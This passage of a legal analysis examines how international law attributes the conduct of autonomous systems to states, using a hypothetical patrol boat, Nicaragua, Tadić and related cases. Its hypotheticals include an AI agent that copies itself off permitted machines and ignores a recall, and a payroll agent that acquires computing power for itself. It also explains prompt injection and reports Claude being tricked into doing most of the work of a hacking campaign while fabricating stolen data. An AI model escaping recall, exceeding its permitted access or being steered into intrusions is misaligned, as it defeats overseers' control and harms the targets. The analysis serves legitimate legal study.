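Gupta replies that every reference to organs, entities and groups in the ILC Articles is meant to identify human beings, so a state's own law cannot make software an organ. If a fully autonomous system went rogue, he would rely instead on the state's duty to prevent harm from activities under its control. A would then be responsible for its own carelessness, not for the ramming itself. Gupta concedes that AI systems might eventually become so independent, especially in cyberspace, that attributing them to any state would be questionable, so his disagreement with Lee is partly about timing.

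Lee's doubt matters less for a navy than it first appears, because an actor's independence has never prevented attribution. Soldiers have minds of their own, but their official acts are still the state's. If the patrol boat is a thing, its conduct is that of the officers who use it. If it were somehow a person, it would be close to an organ of the state, because it would be doing naval work under naval command. The legal nature of AI would matter more for a system outside the state's own structure, where no naval command linked its acts to the state.

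### What states have agreed

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's parties held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The parties, now 128, decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

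In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Under another, policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. The group's 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, adds that every internationally wrongful act of a state entails that state's responsibility, including acts that involve autonomous weapons. This more or less repeats Article 1 of the ILC Articles and leaves open when a weapon's behaviour counts as the state's conduct.

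By December 2025 the group had reached provisional consensus on the wording of a fuller draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The draft repeated that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and that the law of armed conflict binds states, warring parties and individuals but not machines. It also recommended that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. A government that followed this advice would not deploy a boat that could discard its own distance limit.

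The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. At a later preparatory meeting, the group's chair said that the agreed elements covered human judgement and control as well as responsibility and accountability (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including human review of the targets that AI selects.

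The Review Conference in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an "international instrument", and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that drafters replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" at around 3:30 a.m., after Russia refused the stronger word.

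On attribution, the talks rule out only the answer that responsibility passes to the machine and ends there. Gaeta, Boutin and Pacholska could all accept the language about machines. A machine's lack of obligations does not by itself prevent its conduct from being the state's, since a finance ministry has no international obligations of its own and its conduct is still the state's.

The agreed elements are also weak as law. The day before the group adopted them, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Portugal's delegate said the group was not developing new international law. The elements deal mostly with armed conflict and with weapons that select and engage targets, whereas A's boat was on a peacetime patrol with orders to keep its distance. The ramming case therefore depends almost entirely on the general rules of state responsibility.

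### The navy's boat and the contractor's boat

If A's navy operated the boat, A would gain little by arguing that a machine is not an organ, because B can point to the officers, whose conduct falls under Article 4. Most of the writers would attribute the ramming to A on some basis. Boutin's view, as Gupta describes it, gives A its best defence, but only if the boat was fully autonomous and had gone beyond its mandate. Even then, B could complain about how A had developed, bought or supervised it. A has a better argument if an outsider had seized the controls, because on the tool view the outsider was then using the boat. A may still be responsible for leaving it easy to seize.

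With a contractor, the result depends much more on who decided what. If naval officers chose when and where the boat sailed, and the company's technicians only maintained it, the deployment was the navy's and Article 4 applies as before. If the company ran the patrols itself, Article 5 would cover the ramming if a law of A's gave the company public authority, such as a power to police the strait, and the boat was on that kind of duty at the time. The commentary calls this a narrow category, and a law that only allows the company to operate boats is not enough. If B found no law granting public authority, it would have to show under Article 8 that A had instructed, directed or controlled the company.

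Under the tool view, B can attribute the boat's act only to the company, because the company's employees used the boat. Pacholska's proposal might let B attribute the act to A, if a boat that performs a naval task could be A's agent no matter who owns it. But she wrote about weapons that a state fields itself, and it isn't clear that she would extend the idea to a contractor's boat. B's captain may also be unable to tell a navy boat from a contractor's, since the difference could lie in a service agreement that B has never seen.

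## Acts beyond authority or against instructions

If A's navy operated the boat, A cannot disown the boat's act on the ground that it crossed the 500-metre limit set by the officers. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's (ILC) Articles, what an organ does in its official capacity is the state's act "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The same rule applies to anyone else to whom the law has given governmental authority. Lawyers call an act that exceeds authority *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers".

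Article 7 concerns only attribution. According to the commentary, the fact that someone ignored instructions may still be relevant to the separate question of whether the state breached an obligation.

### Why a state cannot plead its own orders

Without this rule, a state could escape responsibility by issuing orders that forbid the act. A's navy could easily put "never touch another ship" in every boat's mission file and then disown every collision. Under Article 3, a state's own law cannot make a wrongful act lawful. The Commission saw that a state could get around Article 3 if it could use its internal rules to show that the act was not its own.

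Proof was also a problem. In 1898 Italy, then in a dispute with Peru, asked other governments for their opinions. Britain replied that governments should always answer for what their agents do by virtue of their official capacity. Spain's reason was that in most cases there would otherwise be "no practical way of proving" whether an agent had acted on orders. B has the same difficulty with the patrol boat, because B cannot read the mission file and A could edit it after the collision.

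In 1885 the United States favoured a narrower rule, under which a state was not liable for officials who acted outside both their real and their apparent authority. The Commission thinks the difference was probably small, since someone without even apparent authority is hardly acting as an official. By the 1930 codification conference at The Hague, most of the governments that answered its questionnaire preferred the broader rule.

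### Soldiers who disobeyed

*Youmans (U.S.) v. United Mexican States*, decided by the Mexico/U.S.A. General Claims Commission in 1926, arose from a wage dispute in the Mexican town of Angangueo in 1880. A labourer quarrelled with an American engineer over about twelve cents, and the engineer shot him in the legs. A mob of about a thousand people surrounded the house where the engineer and two other Americans, one of them Henry Youmans, were sheltering. The mayor sent troops to stop the attack, but they fired on the house and killed one of the Americans. The mob set the roof alight, and soldiers and rioters killed the other two as they came out.

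Mexico argued that it should not answer for one officer and ten soldiers who had orders to protect the Americans and attacked them instead. The commission replied that soldiers who loot or injure people always break some rule set by their superiors, so if disobedience made an act personal, no state would be liable for such misdeeds. These men had been on duty, with their commanding officer present. The evidence did not show whose weapons had killed the Americans, but the commission did not need that fact to hold Mexico liable. It awarded Youmans's son $20,000.

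Unlike the soldiers at Angangueo, the two Mexican officers in the France and Mexico Mixed Claims Commission's *Jean-Baptiste Caire Case* (1929) were not on an official errand. They tried to extort money from a Frenchman and, when that failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. The commission still held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted "under cover of their status as officers" and had used means that their status made available to them. It added that Mexico would have been responsible even if their superiors had countermanded an order.

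The ICJ applied the same rule to an army in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Ugandan troops were in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and any Congolese consent to their presence had ended by 8 August 1998, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005). That December, Uganda's president announced by radio that he would not tolerate commercial activity by his forces there. Officers and soldiers looted and traded anyway. A Ugandan inquiry found that one general, James Kazini, had issued orders against the misconduct mainly to protect himself.

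In the extracts in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the court calls it "irrelevant" for attribution whether the troops disobeyed instructions or exceeded their authority. The looting was therefore Uganda's act, whatever the authorities had done to stop it, even though the court found no credible evidence of a government policy to exploit the Congo's resources. Uganda had also breached a duty of vigilance, because nobody checked that the president's orders were followed up. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* reports that in 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in five yearly instalments, a sum that also covered its other violations in the war.

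### Official and private capacity

Article 7 applies only when the organ acts in its official capacity. Even the Mexico/U.S.A. General Claims Commission accepted that a government is not responsible for malicious acts that soldiers commit in a private capacity. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, conduct far enough removed from an official's functions should count as a private individual's. The test is whether the official was acting with apparent authority.

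The same official can commit both private acts and acts attributable to the state. In the *Mallén* case, which the commentary also cites, a Texas deputy constable attacked a Mexican consul twice. The first assault was private, but the second was attributable to the United States because he used his position to arrest the consul, even though he abused his powers. A selfish motive does not make an act private. The officers who killed Caire wanted money, but the killing was still attributable to the state because they used their position to carry it out.

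There is no need to separate official from private conduct if the misconduct is systematic or recurrent, so that the state knew or ought to have known about it and should have prevented it. If A's boats had been cutting in on foreign ships every week for a year, A could not treat the latest collision as an isolated private act.

The exception for private acts may not apply in wartime. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions make a warring party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and neither rule mentions official capacity. The ICJ relied on both in the Uganda case. It also held that the soldiers' military status and function in the Congo made their conduct attributable to Uganda, so it didn't have to decide whether a soldier at war can ever act privately.

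### A machine with no private life

A soldier is off duty for part of most days and may have private motives, such as debts or a grudge against a neighbour. Without an exception for private conduct, his whole life would count as state action. In an early debate at the International Law Commission, one speaker said that an official exercising public authority acts as an organ and not as an individual, except when he steps outside his functions. A patrol boat has no private capacity in which to act. The Commission's separate work on the immunity of officials, which the University of Birmingham's *Crime and Capacity in the ILC’s work on State officials’ immunity* discusses, treats acts that officials perform purely for their own benefit as a mark of private conduct. That test does not make the ramming private either, because nobody supposes that the boat rammed the ship for its own benefit.

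The private capacity may belong to a person. Suppose a lieutenant borrows the boat at night to smuggle cigarettes, and it hits a ship on the way. His errand is private, and the collision may be too. But he has the boat only because of his rank, and if he relied on its naval markings to get past a customs patrol, the case begins to resemble *Caire*.

A machine might also act "privately" when it does something remote from its task. For example, an AI agent assigned to the navy's payroll might start renting out the navy's computers to strangers and spend the proceeds on more computing power for itself. The commentary's phrase about conduct far removed from official functions would seem to fit. But an official's private act is still somebody's act, and a court can try the official for it. If the agent's conduct were private, it would be nobody's. A lightning strike is nobody's act either, but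 the comparison is not very persuasive because A chose to run the payroll agent and gave it the passwords.

The test of apparent authority is also easier to apply to a boat than to software. B's crew could see the flag and hull number. An AI agent that breaks into a port's network may present no credentials, or false ones, so there is no appearance of authority to go by. A court would have to rely more heavily on the means, such as whose servers, passwords and list of targets the agent used.

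Kyyrönen (2015) argues in *Machines Making Decisions* that autonomous systems by definition cannot act ultra vires (beyond their authority) in the legal sense, because attribution always runs through a person or group of people. On this view, the 500-metre limit would be an equipment setting rather than an order to a subordinate. Article 7 would concern only the officers, who launched the boat on duty and broke no rule in doing so.

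This is simpler than treating the boat as a disobedient sailor, and it usually gives the same result. If the boat is a tool, the ramming is the officers' conduct, and Article 4 attributes it to A without any need for Article 7. If Pacholska is right that a state could treat the boat as its agent, the boat's departure from its orders is what Article 7 was written to cover. A cannot escape attribution on either view by citing the 500-metre order.

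### Is every act of a state-run agent attributable?

These points suggest a sweeping conclusion, which someone acting for B might argue for as follows:

1. What an organ does in its official capacity is the state's act, even if it exceeds its authority or breaks its instructions.
2. When an organ runs an autonomous agent, what the agent does counts as the organ's conduct.
3. Organs run these agents for official purposes.
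4. An autonomous agent has no private capacity.
5. So nothing the agent does can fall outside the organ's official capacity.
6. Therefore every act of a state-run agent is an act of the state.

The cases support the first premise about as well as any proposition in this field. The second premise is the tool view, which has difficulties with systems that rewrite their own rules. The third is a factual claim, and the lieutenant's smuggling trip is an exception to it.

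The fifth premise does not strictly follow from the fourth. An act that is not private may still not be official, because it may not be the organ's act at all. A navy lorry has no private capacity, for example, but its journey is not official if a thief is driving it. The conclusion also depends on the word "run", since the state must still be running the agent when it acts. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that misbehaves while its operators are in charge.

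### When the agent breaks an explicit prohibition

The ramming is a case of this kind if the planning software selected a collision to stop B's ship from pulling away. The boat was on duty and doing the job its officers had set, and only its method was wrong. Attribution to the state is harder to justify in *Youmans*, because the soldiers there defeated the purpose of their mission, whereas the boat went too far in carrying out its own.

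Attribution under Article 7 does not depend on defiance. A sailor's act would be attributable to the state whether he misheard an order or deliberately disobeyed it. A therefore could not avoid attribution by arguing that the boat's planner, unlike a human soldier who understands an order and defies it, merely gave the limit too little weight.

The result is the same if the forbidden method is more surprising. Suppose the boat had kept B's ship in view by breaking into the radar system of a port in State C. The boat's officers might never have imagined this, and State C would have its own complaint. But the intrusion would still be a means of carrying out the patrol, so it could hardly count as private conduct.

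### When the agent copies itself and ignores a recall

Suppose that A's cyber command assigns an AI agent to map B's naval networks and forbids it to leave A's machines. The agent copies itself to rented servers in State C. On Friday the command recalls the agent and deletes the original. The copy keeps running, and on Sunday it shuts down the traffic control system of one of B's harbours.

A's simplest defence, that the mandate ended on Friday, is weak because a recall is another instruction, and a state can be responsible for acts that violate its instructions. The commission in *Caire* thought Mexico would have been responsible even if the order had been countermanded. Uganda remained responsible for its troops' looting even though its president had told them to stop. If a recall were enough to end responsibility, A could issue one whenever an operation began to look embarrassing.

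A would be only partly right to add that the copy no longer uses its equipment. The servers belong to a company in State C, but A supplied the software, the assignment and probably the passwords.

A might do better with the law on rebels. The commentary says that a rebel movement's conduct is generally not attributed to the state, provided that the movement's structures and organisation remain independent of the state's. A soldier's conduct is still attributed to the state when he disobeys orders, but generally not when he joins an insurrection. A could argue that a copy which has left its network and ignores its commands should be treated like an insurgent. B replies that rebels fight for their own cause, while the copy is still carrying out A's assignment two days later.

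That answer gets weaker with time. If a criminal group finds the copy two years later and retrains it for bank fraud, it would be strange to call the fraud A's act just because A's engineers wrote the code. There is no obvious date between Sunday's shutdown and the bank fraud on which the copy stops being A's. A gunner is still using a shell after firing it, even though he cannot call it back, but the shell lands within a minute or so. It is much less natural to say officers are "using" software they deleted last year.

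A's duties also depend on how its act is described. If A's only act was to release an agent able to copy itself, that act is over, and the shutdown of the harbour is one of its effects. Under Article 14, a breach that is not continuing is complete when the act is performed, even if its effects continue. If the copy's conduct is also attributable to A, A must also end any continuing wrong. Boutin regards this duty to stop, which exists alongside the duty to repair, as one of the features that make state responsibility suited to AI. A may be unable to comply if it has lost the copy. A plea of force majeure would probably fail, because A built an agent that could get out.

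### When an outsider takes over

If a hacker seizes the control link and steers the boat into B's ship, the second premise of the argument that every act is attributable fails. A's officers are no longer running the boat, so the ramming isn't their conduct. The commentary on Article 7 does not discuss hijacked machines. The closest cases it covers are those in which somebody misuses the state's property or its appearance.

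A thief who shoots someone with a stolen navy rifle has used the state's equipment, but that doesn't satisfy *Caire*, where the officers had their means because of their status. The thief has no official status, and nobody placed the rifle at his disposal. Article 7 doesn't cover an impostor in a stolen uniform either, even if he completely fools his victim. It applies to people who already are organs or hold governmental authority, and apparent authority helps only to determine whether such a person was acting officially. The same reasoning applies to the hacked boat, however clearly B's crew could read its hull number. A might still be responsible for its own failure to guard the rifle, the uniform or the control link.

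Many attacks on software don't take control of it. An outsider could broadcast false satellite signals that make the boat's navigation system miscalculate the position of B's ship. Or, in an attack known as prompt injection, someone could hide a sentence in a document that an AI agent will read, and the agent might treat it as an instruction. In both cases A's officers are still running the system, which is working normally on corrupted input.

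These cases resemble a bribed official more than a stolen rifle. The commentary treats taking a bribe to perform an official act as a form of ultra vires conduct under Article 7. If one state bribes another's official, the bribing state is responsible too, and the official's own state may be responsible to a third state that is harmed. By analogy, if State D tricked the boat into ramming B's ship, B might have a claim against both A and D. The analogy isn't exact, because a bribed official has done wrong and a deceived navigation system has not. But Article 7 does not require the organ to be at fault, and a sentry who opens fire because an enemy agent lied to him is still acting as an organ of the state.

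It may be hard to tell seizure from deception after the event, and A has a strong incentive to report a seizure. B then has the same worry the Spanish government had in 1898, because it cannot inspect A's systems to see who was giving the commands. A court should be wary of a hijacking claim made without evidence. In *Youmans*, the commission considered it relevant that Mexico had produced nothing to disprove the soldiers' guilt. The equivalent evidence for A would be its control logs, and if A refuses to produce them, the court may well count the refusal against it.

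### California's AB 316

California bars a similar excuse in private disputes. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

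Like Article 7, the law removes a defence without deciding liability. A plaintiff in California normally still has to show a lack of ordinary care, and the defendant may present evidence about causation or foreseeability. A company whose delivery robot ran someone over could not argue that the robot itself decided to do it, but could argue that a hacker was steering.

Article 7 prevents a state from using its orders as an excuse, while AB 316 prevents a company from using its machine's independence as one. A state might try both excuses, arguing that it forbade the ramming and that the boat acted alone. Article 7 plainly defeats the first excuse, but defeating the second depends on the tool view or something like it, because no international rule expressly bars it as AB 316 does. One American state's civil code is not evidence of what international law requires, but it does show that a legislature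 can bar the second excuse in a few lines without first settling what kind of thing an AI system is.

### Outsiders who exceed their instructions

If A hires a private company that has no governmental authority, and the company's boat breaks the 500-metre limit while shadowing B's ships, Article 7 does not apply. Attribution then depends on Article 8, which covers outsiders whom a state instructs, directs or controls.

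The starting point there is more favourable to A. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If they do, the question is whether the unauthorised act was "really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". B could argue that a collision is incidental to following a ship at close range, while A could argue that a company ordered to keep its distance went beyond its mission when it closed in.

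A state could therefore reduce its exposure by giving the patrols to a contractor. An order to stay 500 metres away does not prevent the navy boat's conduct from being attributed to A, but it may do so for a boat run by the company. A loses this advantage if the company was under its effective control when the collision happened, because the company's conduct is then attributable to A even if it ignored particular instructions.

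## Control tests for groups and companies outside the state

A militia or company that runs the patrol boat usually is not an organ of A and holds no governmental authority. To treat the ramming as A's act, B must then rely on Article 8 of the ILC Articles, which covers people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of," a state.

Chen and colleagues treat instructions, direction and control as three separate routes to attribution. A state gives instructions when it orders or requests a particular operation, even if the order is not detailed. Direction is a continuing relationship in which the state leads and guides the group without express orders. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, could be an example if someone proves which state was behind it. Control is the most disputed route because two international courts have defined it differently.

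### Nicaragua (1986): complete dependence and effective control

In the early 1980s the United States paid, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued over the contras' conduct and over attacks on its ports.

The CIA carried out many of the port attacks using men from unidentified Latin American countries, whom it called "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets", rather than the contras. The International Court of Justice found that the US president had authorised a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports, and that people paid by the agency had laid the mines early in 1984, on its instructions and under the supervision of American agents. The court therefore attributed the mining to the United States. It also attributed to the United States several raids on oil installations and a naval base, because American agents had helped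 to plan and direct them and had supplied the speedboats and guns. It did not attribute an air attack on Managua's airport to the United States, because there was no evidence that the CIA had planned it, although according to a press report the rebels had bought the plane from the CIA.

The court asked whether the contras themselves depended on the United States so heavily, and were so firmly under its control, that the law should treat them as an American organ. Lawyers now call this test complete dependence, and a group that meets it is in the same legal position as the state's own army. The contras did not meet it. Small armed bands had existed before any American support, and the contras kept fighting after the US Congress ended military funding in 1984. A congressional committee had described them as an independent force that Washington could control only by threatening to stop the aid.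 The court thought this threat gave the United States a good deal of potential control, but saw no clear evidence that it had exercised that control in all fields.

The other test, effective control, concerns particular operations. Nicaragua accused the contras of murder, torture and kidnapping. To attribute these acts to the United States, it had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they happened. Even a decisive part in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough by itself. The court reasoned that the contras could well have committed such acts without American control. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including arming and training the contras.

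### Tadić (1999): overall control

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was tried for crimes against non-Serb civilians. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* places the case in the Prijedor area of Bosnia, where detention camps held such civilians after the Serb takeover in 1992. Some of the charges applied only in an international armed conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

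The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 1999) rejected the use of effective control as a single test for all groups. It argued that these rules exist to stop states from acting through private people and then disowning them, and that the degree of control required can vary with the circumstances. A lone saboteur belongs to no chain of command, so his crime can't be attributed to a state unless the state gave him specific instructions. A member of an organised armed group normally follows the group's commanders. If a state controls the group as a whole, it should therefore be responsible for what the group does, even when the group disobeys the state's orders, much as it is responsible for disobedient soldiers.

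The chamber also relied on earlier decisions. A claims tribunal had held Iran responsible when revolutionary guards forced Americans out of the country in February 1979, without asking who had ordered each expulsion. The European Court of Human Rights had held Turkey responsible for the policies of the authorities in northern Cyprus, although nobody had shown that Turkey controlled them in detail.

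Overall control requires the state to equip or finance the group and also to coordinate its military activity or help plan it in general terms. Money and weapons alone are not enough, and the ICTY pointed out that other states had not blamed the backers of movements such as the African National Congress for what those movements did. For individuals and unorganised groups, the ICTY still required either specific instructions or public approval after the event.

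The Bosnian Serb army met the test because Yugoslavia continued to pay and supply it, and to help plan and supervise its operations, after formally withdrawing from Bosnia in May 1992.

### Bosnian Genocide (2007): the International Court's answer

Bosnia's case against Serbia involved both approaches because it concerned the same army. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men at Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice found no evidence that Yugoslavia's army had taken part in the massacres or that its political leaders had planned them. Belgrade paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers, but that did not automatically make them Yugoslav organs. The Bosnian Serb army also had some real autonomy by July 1995, so it was not completely dependent on Yugoslavia.

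The remaining basis for attribution was Article 8. The court required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred, and for an accusation this grave the proof had to be "fully conclusive". But some members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had apparently decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. The International Court of Justice (2007) held by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, and by twelve to three that it had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide.

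The court accepted that overall control might be a suitable test of whether a conflict is international, but rejected it as a test of whether a state is responsible for a massacre. It thought this looser test would make states answer for conduct too remote from their own organs. The International Law Commission (2001) had already played down *Tadić* because the tribunal was trying individuals and deciding which rules of war applied.

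The ICTY had anticipated this objection. It reasoned that classifying a conflict and attributing conduct both depend on whether a group was acting for a state, so the answer should be the same for both. But classifying a conflict as international extends legal protection to more victims, while attribution treats a group's crimes as the state's own, so it is not illogical to require more control for attribution. The tribunal's worry about evasion is harder to answer, because a state that wants deniability can meet every part of the overall control test without ordering any particular operation.

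Most courts and scholars now follow the ICJ. According to Chen and colleagues, the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland also do so in their statements on cyber operations. The ICRC and some scholars prefer overall control for organised armed groups. A special rule of overall control might develop for cyber operations, but Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that one exists.

### Control over people and control over machines

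All three tests measure a state's control over people, not how closely an operator supervises a machine. The two are easy to confuse because "control" is also central to the debate over autonomous weapons, where "meaningful human control" refers to whether people understand a weapon, can predict it and can stop it. If A's navy left its own boat unsupervised for a month, the ramming would still be attributable to A, because the navy is a state organ and B would not need to rely on Article 8.

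The two writers whom Pacholska cites nevertheless apply effective control to fully autonomous machines. Their approach has some merit, because a state that fields such a machine gives it equipment and a general aim but does not direct its particular acts, roughly as the United States did with the contras. If arming rebels is not enough to attribute to a state a massacre it never ordered, one might ask why launching software should be enough to attribute a collision to it.

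Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, reply that Article 4 applies directly when a state's own organ deploys the system. Article 8 matters only if the state deploys it through an outsider, and neither rule depends on whether a human or a machine carried out the act. The wording of Article 8 supports them, since it refers to a "person or group of persons". A practical objection to the rival view is that it would let a navy reduce its responsibility by watching its boats less.

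The reply assumes that the boat's conduct is the navy's, which is the tool view again. A boat that rewrites its own rules is as difficult for Nayak and colleagues as for Gaeta. But if the tool view fails for such a boat, effective control is a poor replacement. The ICJ held that the contras, who had their own cause, remained responsible for their own acts, whereas if the boat's conduct were not A's, nobody would be responsible for the ramming itself.

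Nayak and colleagues also propose a treaty clause that could leave B worse off. It would make a state responsible for what an autonomous cyber system does "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that the system had scored well enough for human control at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. If a similar clause covered boats, A could argue that the ramming broke the 500-metre limit and so fell outside the authorisation, an argument that Article 7 currently rules out.

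### The militia's boat and the company's boat

When a militia or company runs the boat, B has to connect the boat's act to the operator and the operator's conduct to A. The table assumes the tool view for the first step, so the boat's act is the operator's, and applies each test to the second step.

| Who ran the boat, and what A did | Complete dependence | Instructions or effective control | Overall control |
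|---|---|---|---|
| A militia, to which A gives boats and money | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| A militia that A supplies and also helps with general planning | Not met | Not met | Met |
| The same militia, but the boat breaks the militia's own 500-metre order | Not met | Not met | Met, since nobody need have ordered the act |
| A militia whose patrol A's officers direct, and the boat breaks their 500-metre order | Not met on this fact alone | Probably met | Met if A also supports the militia |
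| A militia with no real autonomy from A | Met, whatever order the boat broke | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| A company that A orders to shadow B's ships at 500 metres | Not met | Disputed | Unlikely to apply |
| A company whose patrol A's officers direct | Not met on this fact alone | Probably met | Unlikely to apply |

The boat's disobedience makes little difference to attribution. If A only helps with general planning, A lacks effective control whether or not the boat obeyed the militia. If A has overall control, the militia's misconduct is A's act even if neither A nor the militia wanted it.

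Disobedience matters more if A's officers were directing the patrol, because the courts disagree about what *Nicaragua* requires. The ICTY read the judgment as requiring specific instructions to commit the unlawful act. On that reading, a ramming that the software chose could never be attributed to A through a militia, since nobody ordered it. The ICJ's own wording is less strict. It refers to control of the operation in which the violation happened, and in 2007 the court treated instructions and effective control as alternatives. B would therefore have to show that A controlled the patrol, but not that A ordered the collision.

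A may also keep some control through the software, for example by giving the militia boats that A's engineers can switch off remotely. Chen and colleagues describe effective control as lasting from the start of an operation to its end and including the power to frustrate its success. The switch gives A that power, but an unused switch probably isn't enough, because the ICJ was unwilling to treat the United States' potential control over the contras as control it had actually exercised. If A's engineers also chose the route and target ship for each patrol, B would have a much better case, and if they worked for A's navy, B could also point to their own conduct under Article 4.

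In the company's case, the dispute is over who bears the risk when a lawful job goes wrong. *Tadić* is less favourable to the state than the Commission's test of whether the act was incidental to the mission. In the tribunal's example, a state asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, but the detective seriously mistreats the diplomat. The tribunal would hold the state responsible because it had entrusted the detective with the task. By that reasoning, A would be responsible for the company's ramming despite the 500-metre order. The overall control test is less likely to help B, because the tribunal designed it for military and paramilitary groups. A security company with armed crews and a chain of command might qualify, but an ordinary shipping contractor would not.

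### The espionage campaign that used Claude

On 13 November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* summarises the company's findings. A group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The hackers divided the work into small tasks and convinced Claude that it was helping to fix security weaknesses. People built the framework and supervised, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to extracting data and judging its value. Claude also made things up, including some of the data and credentials it claimed to have taken.

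Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. But "state-sponsored" is not a category in the ILC Articles, and the term could describe several different relationships.

If GTG-1002 was a unit of a Chinese ministry or of the army, Article 4 would make its operation China's act, however much of the work Claude did. If the group was a private business, a victim state would need to show that officials had asked for this operation or had controlled it. A list of targets from an official would be strong evidence. The official need not have approved each step Claude took, because instructions can be general as long as the conduct can be traced back to them.

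Payment might be much weaker evidence of state control. Just Security describes many Chinese hacking groups as businesses that break into organisations widely and sell what they find to government and commercial customers. Buying stolen files is not the same as instructing someone to steal them. Under Article 11, a state can adopt private conduct as its own afterwards, but it must do so clearly, and a secret purchase hardly does that. The looser *Tadić* test would not obviously support attribution either, because a hacking business is not an organised armed group.

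Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, which is good evidence of their purposes. But attribution under Article 8 depends on what an official asked the hackers to do, and that request may never have passed through Anthropic's systems. Automation could make the request harder to find, because an operation that involves fewer people leaves fewer who know who ordered it. Even if the spying were attributed to a state, the victim would have to identify an obligation that the spying breached, and international law has no general ban on peacetime espionage.

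### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk anti-aircraft missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. An international investigation traced the missile system to a Russian army brigade and the launch site to an area held by pro-Russian separatists. In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had breached its duties under air law. In July, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths. Russia appealed the Council's decision to the ICJ in September.

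The human rights court did not need to determine who had fired the missile, because it held Russia responsible for the acts of both the separatists and Russian forces. It had already found that Russia had effective control of the separatist areas from 11 May 2014. Effective control here means control over territory, which differs from its meaning in *Nicaragua*. The court had reasoned similarly about Turkey and northern Cyprus.

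The court thought that the crew had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. It still held Russia responsible, because nobody had taken adequate precautions to make sure that the target was military. The same reasoning could cover a missile whose software picked the wrong aircraft. The victims' states would not have to prove whether the crew or the software erred, provided that the supplying state was responsible for the people who launched the missile.

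Russia's relationship with the separatists went far beyond one missile system, and the MH17 case arose under a human rights treaty, so the ruling does not establish that whoever supplies a weapon is responsible for its mistakes. If A merely gave boats to a militia on a coast that A did not control, B could not rely on the ruling in the same way. B's position would be much stronger if A's troops held the harbour.

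### The incentive to use proxies

A high threshold for control seems to reward states for working through outsiders. Chen and colleagues report the argument that states can deliberately keep their part in cyber operations below effective control, and so benefit from them without legal responsibility. Harbouring hackers, paying them, giving them tools and tolerating what they do are all insufficient for attribution under Article 8.

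*Bosnian Genocide* shows how much a state can save when a group's acts are not attributed to it. The International Court of Justice's remedy was a declaration that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the massacre. The court awarded no compensation for the breach because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the killings. Bosnia would not have had to show this if the genocide had been Serbia's own act.

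It is less certain that the legal threshold leads states to use proxies. The United States mined Nicaragua's ports before the ICJ had formulated effective control. President Reagan afterwards told a television interviewer that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines. A former contra leader said the CIA had told his organisation to claim attacks carried out by the CIA's own hired men, although the court thought his evidence on the attacks was probably hearsay. Governments had political reasons for secrecy long before the test existed. Proxies may also be cheaper, or have skills and local knowledge that the state lacks.

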